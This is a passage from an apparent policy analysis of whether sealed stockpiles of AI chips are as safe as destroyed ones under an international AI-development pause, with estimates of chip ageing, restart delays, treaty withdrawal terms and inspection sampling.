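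If those were all H100s and one rival held them, it could complete the run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 97 days. A country that had destroyed its chips could not do the same, but one with a million sealed H100s could finish at the same time as the rival if it restarted them within 67 days of the rival's start, or within 38 days if half had failed. Ageing therefore weakens the hedge too, which gives an owner who relies on the hedge good reason to pay for maintenance.

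In Gan's model, a slow restart puts a country that has complied with the pause at a disadvantage. The model subtracts the time a country needs to resume development from the time it has to answer a rival's secret advance, although the worked example sets this delay to zero. In that example, the country has 8.6 months to respond 12 months into a pause. A two-month restart delay would leave 6.6 months, slightly less than the 6.9 that cooperation requires. The agreement would then become unstable within its first year, instead of after almost 19 months.

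Whether a country may use its stockpile as a hedge depends on the treaty. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a country that withdraws must give 12 months' notice. During that time, it must hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to approved control or make them permanently inoperable, so it can't lawfully leave with its reserve. It could use the chips only if the leading members agreed to lift the restrictions or if it broke the agreement. Other countries would have reason to fear a breach from the start.

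### When the argument holds

A sealed stockpile is nearly as safe as a destroyed one if its owner also runs a much larger permitted fleet and could misuse that fleet just as easily. The same is true if the owner has its own chip factories but no building in which to run the stored modules, since it could make new chips while it put up the building. It can also be true of a small stockpile if the dangerous training run is very large and research has really stopped. A reserve of 10,000 H100s would need 80 years to complete a run of 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, so destroying it would add little safety.

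A sealed stockpile is not nearly as safe as a destroyed one when the stored chips are most of what their owner could use. This could happen because the permitted fleet is small, because other countries can lock or destroy it in a crisis, or because the owner has no access to chip factories. The difference in safety is greatest for complete racks left in their data centres after the world has shut down chip production. Ten years at a 2 percent annual loss would lengthen a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP on a million H100s from 29 to 36 days, while a country without chips might need a decade to begin. Better algorithms would shorten the run again.

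Physical ageing alone could make a sealed stockpile nearly as safe as a destroyed one only if almost every chip failed, for instance because of a defect nobody could repair, and other countries would need proof that this had happened. Even if inspectors tested 300 random modules and none started, up to about 1 percent of the stockpile might still work. In a stockpile of a million H100s, that would be 10,000 chips, which could perform ten times as much computation in 29 days as the draft treaty allows for a training run.
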